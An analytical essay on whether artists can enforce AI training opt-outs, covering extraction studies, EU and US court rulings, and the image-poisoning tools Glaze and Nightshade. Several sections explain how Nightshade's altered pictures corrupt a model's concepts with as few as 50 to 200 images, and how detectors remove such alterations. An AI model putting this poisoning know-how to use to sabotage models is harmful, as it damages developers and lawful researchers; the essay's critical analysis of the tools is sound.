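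Sometimes a model reproduces a training picture almost exactly, which can reveal that the picture was used even if it carried no marker. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. Among these 175 million outputs, they found close copies of about 100 training images. A close copy of a detailed picture is strong evidence that the model trained on it, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. Failing to find a copy is almost no evidence that a picture wasn't used, since even these heavily duplicated images were seldom reproduced. OpenAI also says that models are more likely to repeat content that appears often in the training data. The method therefore works better for famous pictures than for those of a little-known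 illustrator.

Proof that a developer trained on a picture doesn't prove that it breached an opt-out. The developer may have collected the picture before the artist objected, or from the fan's blog, where no objection applied. A marker could help show when and where the picture was collected if the artist used a different one for each site and published the marked pictures only after opting out, but a fan could still copy the marked version.

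The simplest way to prove a breach is to look at the training data. Zhao told the podcast's host how the painter Kelly McKernan found her work in LAION-5B, which anyone could search. Lee (2025), in *A case study of data consent mechanisms*, could study copyright notices and watermarks in DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion text-image pairs, because it is also public. If a developer admits to using such a collection, an artist who finds their work in it has good evidence without testing the model.

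A court can order a developer to disclose private training data. In the authors' suit against Anthropic, the company's records showed which pirate libraries it had downloaded, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. That case concerned piracy and involved no opt-out, but court-ordered disclosure could also reveal whether a developer had kept a work after its owner objected. An artist would first need a plausible claim and a lawyer, and few illustrators can afford a lawyer on their own.

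### When does an opt-out have legal force?

In the European Union, a valid objection removes a company's permission to mine a work for commercial purposes. The Munich Regional Court went further in November 2025, holding that the data-mining exception did not cover lyrics memorised in a model. It found OpenAI liable over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The decision, which was open to appeal, shows that reproduced text can persuade a court that a developer used a work.

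In 2021 LAION downloaded one of the photographer Robert Kneschke's pictures from a stock agency whose terms forbade automated collection in ordinary English. In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because an objection must be readable by software and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret those terms as one. LAION could also rely on a separate exception for scientific research, which opt-outs do not override. *LAION Round 2* (Keller, 2025) describes the state of European opt-outs in its subtitle as "Machine-Readable but Still Not Actionable".

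Artists also have too many opt-out mechanisms to choose from. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, counts at least ten in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, and they sometimes conflict. A developer that missed an objection could argue that the artist had used the wrong mechanism.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these objections. Its code of practice is voluntary, but Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed it, and that signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it in Europe. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. A regulator can demand internal records, which an artist can't do without a lawsuit.

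Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. The list could show that a company scraped a major art platform, but an illustrator's personal site would probably be too small to appear.

American law gives much less weight to the request itself. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and IGN, accused OpenAI of copying its sites in defiance of robots.txt. It relied partly on a law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. If the court had accepted this argument, ignoring robots.txt could have been unlawful even if the training was fair use. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that robots.txt is a request that doesn't control access, like a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.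 A password or an active block is more likely to count as an access control, because a scraper has to get past it.

The dismissal did not end Ziff Davis's ordinary copyright claims, which do not depend on robots.txt. A company that publicly promises to honour an opt-out and secretly breaks the promise might also face a claim for deceiving the public, if somebody could obtain the evidence. But an American illustrator with unmarked pictures and no money for a lawsuit has little prospect of enforcing an opt-out, so Zhao's phrase "no recourse" is close to accurate there. The phrase is too strong for a European publisher that used a recognised signal and can afford to sue, or can persuade a regulator to open the developer's records.

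## Do the failings of opt-outs justify poisoning training data?

An American artist can do very little when a developer ignores an opt-out, so the developer loses nothing by doing so. Zhao concludes that artists need a tool that makes ignoring opt-outs expensive. On Big Brains, he described Nightshade as a way to give "a little bit of teeth" to copyright. Nightshade works by data poisoning, which means placing altered examples in training data so that the resulting model malfunctions.

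The failure of opt-outs isn't enough to justify poisoning training data. If asking companies not to train on their work fails, artists need something firmer, but that could be active blocking, a lawsuit or a new law. The case for poisoning also depends on whether it works and whom else it harms.

Artists have reasons to want a remedy they can use now. Lawsuits take years, and artists who stay offline lose work. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) reports a survey of about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of those, 53% had cut back or expected to, and more than half of that group thought doing so would seriously hurt their careers.

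According to Communications of the ACM, even Spawning, which runs the do-not-train registry, was developing a stronger tool called Kudurru, which can stall a scraper's download with enormous files or send it altered data.

### How the two tools work

Glaze protects an artist's style from people who fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on that artist's pictures. Fine-tuning can take only about 20 pictures and 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Image models convert each picture into numbers that represent its features, including its style. Glaze makes small pixel changes that move those numbers towards a different style, such as Jackson Pollock's, and limits their size so that people barely notice them. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures then associates the artist with the wrong style. In Shan, Cryan and colleagues' tests, 93% of artists rated the protection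 successful, and 87% did so when the artist had altered only a quarter of their online work.

Nightshade changes the pixels in an artist's picture of a cow so that it still looks like a cow to people, and the caption still says "cow", but the picture has the features of, for example, a handbag. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to produce handbags when a user asks for a cow. This takes fewer pictures than one might expect, because a training set may contain billions of images but only a small share show any one subject, and the poison only has to outweigh that share.

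In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and further trained three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 pictures each. Fifty altered pictures of a subject had a marked effect, and with 200 the attack succeeded more than 84% of the time. Earlier attacks typically needed to poison close to 20% of the training set.

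These results date from 2023 and 2024 and apply to the models of that time. A company that trains on billions of pictures would also have many more unaltered pictures of cows, so corrupting its model would probably take more than 200 altered ones.

Of Glaze and Nightshade, only Nightshade is a response to the failure of opt-outs. Glaze makes one artist's style harder to copy but gives companies little reason to stop scraping.

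### Raising the cost of scraping

The Nightshade team's stated aim, quoted by MediaNama, is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed work more expensive, so that licensing becomes a viable alternative. Heather Zheng said the same on the podcast, calling Nightshade a "copyright enforcer" and saying that a model trained on properly licensed data would be fine.

Zhao also argued that poisoning would give small websites more bargaining power. AI companies were already signing licences in 2024, but he thought that small websites were being "coerced" into them. A company could offer a small fee and, if the site refused, scrape it anyway and pay nothing, so the site would accept almost any fee. If companies knew that much of what they scraped was poisoned, they would need clean data, and the site could ask for more.

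Some invented numbers show when this would work. Suppose a developer can license a set of pictures for 10 or scrape it for 1. If some of the pictures may be poisoned, checking them costs another 2, and repairing a poisoned model costs 20. Let *p* be the chance that poison gets past the check. The expected cost of scraping is then:

*1 + 2 + 20p*

| Situation | Expected cost of scraping | Cheaper option |
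|---|---|---|
| No poison, so no need to check | 1 | Scraping |
| 30% chance that poison gets through | 9 | Scraping |
| 40% chance | 11 | Licensing |
| A better detector cuts the chance to 5% | 4 | Scraping |

Licensing becomes cheaper once the chance passes 35%. But poison can help the site even below that point, because the developer would pay up to the expected cost of scraping for a licence. Without poison, the site can't get more than 1. At a 30% chance it could get 8, although a demand for 10 would still fail.

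The developer can also discard every suspicious picture and train on the rest, which avoids both the repair and the licence fee. Shan, Ding and colleagues count this as a success, since it keeps the poisoned picture out of training. The artist then gets the exclusion that an opt-out was supposed to provide, but no payment. That would be a gain for artists who only want to be left out, though it would not create the better-paid licences that Zhao described.

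Both outcomes depend on the poison being hard to remove. If a developer can easily clean an altered picture and train on it, the artist has neither kept the work out of training nor been paid for it.

### How well the alterations survive

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They tried to defeat the protection with widely available software, then asked crowd workers to compare the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, the workers would prefer each kind about half the time. With the best single method of defeating the protection, the median preference for imitations made from protected pictures was above 40% for all three tools. When the researchers picked the best of four methods for each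 image, the protection made no difference on average.

Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to defeat it. Workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glazed pictures with a standard fine-tuning program, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculated from the Glaze paper's figures that this should have been at most 10%. The workers were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice differences that the workers missed, but customers might miss them too, and losing customers is a large part of what artists fear.

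In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), Shan, Wu and colleagues on the Chicago team had disputed an earlier attack on Glaze. According to Hönig and colleagues, the team objected that the attack's evaluation relied on automated scores and that the attack worked poorly on contemporary artists. Those objections don't apply to Hönig and colleagues' own study, which used human judges and found almost the same success rate for contemporary artists as for historical ones.

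This time the team conceded more, confirming in a note on the Glaze Project website that the attack significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on the second. It released version 2.1 with stronger protection. It also said the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured work, so a mimic who removes the protection also loses some of the style. That is a reasonable point about oil paintings, but it is less help to artists who work in flat colours.

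Nightshade has a similar problem. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that recognises altered pictures and removes the alterations. It detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. If it missed two in every 10,000 outside the laboratory, artists would have to post 250,000 altered pictures of cows to get 50 past it.

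When the team released Nightshade, it warned that the tool was unlikely to stay effective over long periods. The team can change the alterations, and a detector trained on the old version may then fail. But the artist always has to alter a picture before a company downloads it and can't update the downloaded copy, while the company can wait for a better removal tool. Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that her group had considered much stronger alterations but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break those too.

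*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image models could remove several kinds of protective alteration. The researchers then redesigned two other protection schemes, UnGANable and SIREN, to withstand this attack, but neither became much more resistant.

*Train in Vain* (2026), a paper on poisoning computer code, reports a different weakness in an earlier tool, CoProtector, which deterred training only when every item in the dataset was poisoned. Developers still gained from using partly poisoned data. Code and pictures differ enough that this result doesn't show whether Nightshade has the same weakness, but artists could never alter every picture on the web either.

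In the invented example, a developer that runs a good detector is probably much closer to the 5% row than to the 40% row. Once built, a detector also costs little per picture, so checking could cost less than 2. The cost argument is valid, but the evidence is against the level of risk it depends on.

### Has poisoning changed what companies do?

There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model or persuaded a company to buy a licence. Zhao told Scientific American that the tool could "theoretically" push companies towards paying. Chicago magazine reported more than 2 million Nightshade downloads by March 2025 but named no damaged model. Downloads are a poor measure of the tool's effect because they count copies of the software, not altered pictures in training sets.

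Judge Cisneros remarked that the lab's tools make models less reliable, but she was only deciding who could see confidential documents, so she didn't measure harm to any particular model either.

A company whose model had been poisoned would have good reason not to disclose it, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Zhao said on the podcast that some people at AI companies were "not terribly happy" about the tools, while many others supported them. This suggests that the companies noticed the tools, but not that they changed what data they buy. Licensing has grown, but lawsuits and the desire for reliable access to data could explain this without Nightshade.

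Zhao also expected companies to keep coming back for new material. An artist could replace old pictures on a website with Nightshaded versions, which crawlers would collect as fresh data. Shawn Shan, who wrote Glaze's algorithm as a PhD student in the lab, acknowledged to The Markup (2023) that Nightshade does nothing about pictures a company has already scraped and trained on. Replacing the pictures online only partly addresses this limit, because the company can keep its clean copies.

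In the same 2024 interview, Zhao said that large language models were "plateauing" because further gains would require far more data than exists. Language models have since improved enormously, partly because developers found methods other than collecting more text from the web. Zhao was talking about language models, so his mistake doesn't directly refute the case for poisoning pictures, but it weakens the idea that companies need a constant supply of newly scraped work. Poisoning new work does less harm to a developer that can get more out of the clean data it already has.

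### Could the tools leave artists worse off?

Hönig and colleagues argue that weak protection can be worse than none, because an artist who trusts Glaze may post pictures they would otherwise have kept offline. Mimics can then use those pictures.

The Chicago team replied that antivirus software and spam filters are also imperfect but still worth having, and that most artists understand that protection needs regular updates. The comparison is only partly right, because an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, whereas a new version of Glaze can't protect a picture that someone has already saved.

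I think the answer depends on what the artist would do without the tool. Illustrators who have to post their work to find commissions lose little by using Glaze beyond some time and visible changes to the picture. Artists who would otherwise keep their best work private could lose a lot if the protection is later broken. The illustrator Eva Toorenent, who uses both tools on every new work, told Communications of the ACM that they give her "a sense of security today" even if someone breaks them later. Her attitude is sensible if the tools don't change what she posts.

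### Who else eats the lunch?

The Week reported that Zhao compared Nightshade to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to stop colleagues from stealing it from the office fridge. Some critics called the tool a cyberattack on AI companies. The comparison is a good reply to them if everyone who trains on a poisoned image took it without permission.

But poison in a public dataset also reaches university groups that download the pictures lawfully, for example under the research exception that LAION relied on in Hamburg, and volunteer projects building open models. These groups are less able than OpenAI or Google to pay for detection and repairs. Zheng's assurance that ethically trained models will be fine covers developers who buy licences, but not researchers who are legally entitled to work without them.

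Artists could reduce this harm by putting a clear NoAI tag on every page with poisoned pictures. Researchers who check for the tag could then avoid those pictures, and the poison would mostly affect people who ignore the tag. This would work like an opt-out with a penalty, which is close to what Zhao wants. It wouldn't help people who receive a list of image addresses without the tags.

Poisoning could also be misused deliberately, for example by a company that wants to damage a rival's model. Zhao acknowledged this risk in 2023 but said it would be difficult to do real damage to larger models trained on billions of samples, according to The Blaze. This fits poorly with the claim that 100 or 200 pictures are enough to make a model draw a car instead of a cow. Perhaps Zhao meant that an attacker could spoil one subject but not a whole model. Even so, anything that protects a large model from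 saboteurs also protects it from artists who poison their work.

It is unclear whether poisoning is legal. Artists can generally alter their own pictures and publish them, and a developer chooses to download them. However, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly transmitting information or code in order to damage a computer without authorisation. A developer could try to argue that a spoiled model is damage of this kind and that the team's publicly stated purpose shows intent, but it would have to explain why the artist is responsible for a file that the developer fetched. No court seems to have ruled on this.

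If courts decide that training is fair use, the comparison with a stolen lunch becomes weaker, since the developer would have had a legal right to train on the work. Artists could still object morally and publish altered pictures, but it would be harder to describe the tool as enforcing copyright.

### The work still falls on the artist

Toorenent dislikes opt-outs because they leave artists to protect themselves: "if you ask nicely, we won't break into your house". Poisoning also leaves protection to artists, who have to learn about the tools, run each new picture through Nightshade and then Glaze, and repeat this when a new version comes out. Many artists work on phones or tablets that can't run the software. The lab responded with WebGlaze, a free service that runs Glaze on rented servers, though artists need an invitation to use it.

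Zhao concedes the point about Glaze, saying on the podcast that putting the onus on individual artists was "just not going to be enough". Nightshade was partly a response to this. If enough people used it to make scraping risky, companies would have a reason to license pictures from everyone, including artists who had never heard of it. A robots.txt file can't do that because it covers only its own site. But someone who uses Nightshade works mostly for other people's benefit, and those people benefit only if many others use it too.

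Zhao and Zheng don't present Glaze or Nightshade as a permanent answer. On its page about Glaze, the lab calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will protect artists while legal and regulatory efforts take hold. When the two were asked in August 2024 what they would like to be discussing in two or three years, Zheng gave the "dream answer" that nobody needed either tool any more. Zhao said it would be "awesome" if new laws made them less necessary. In November 2026 the Glaze Project was still offering both.
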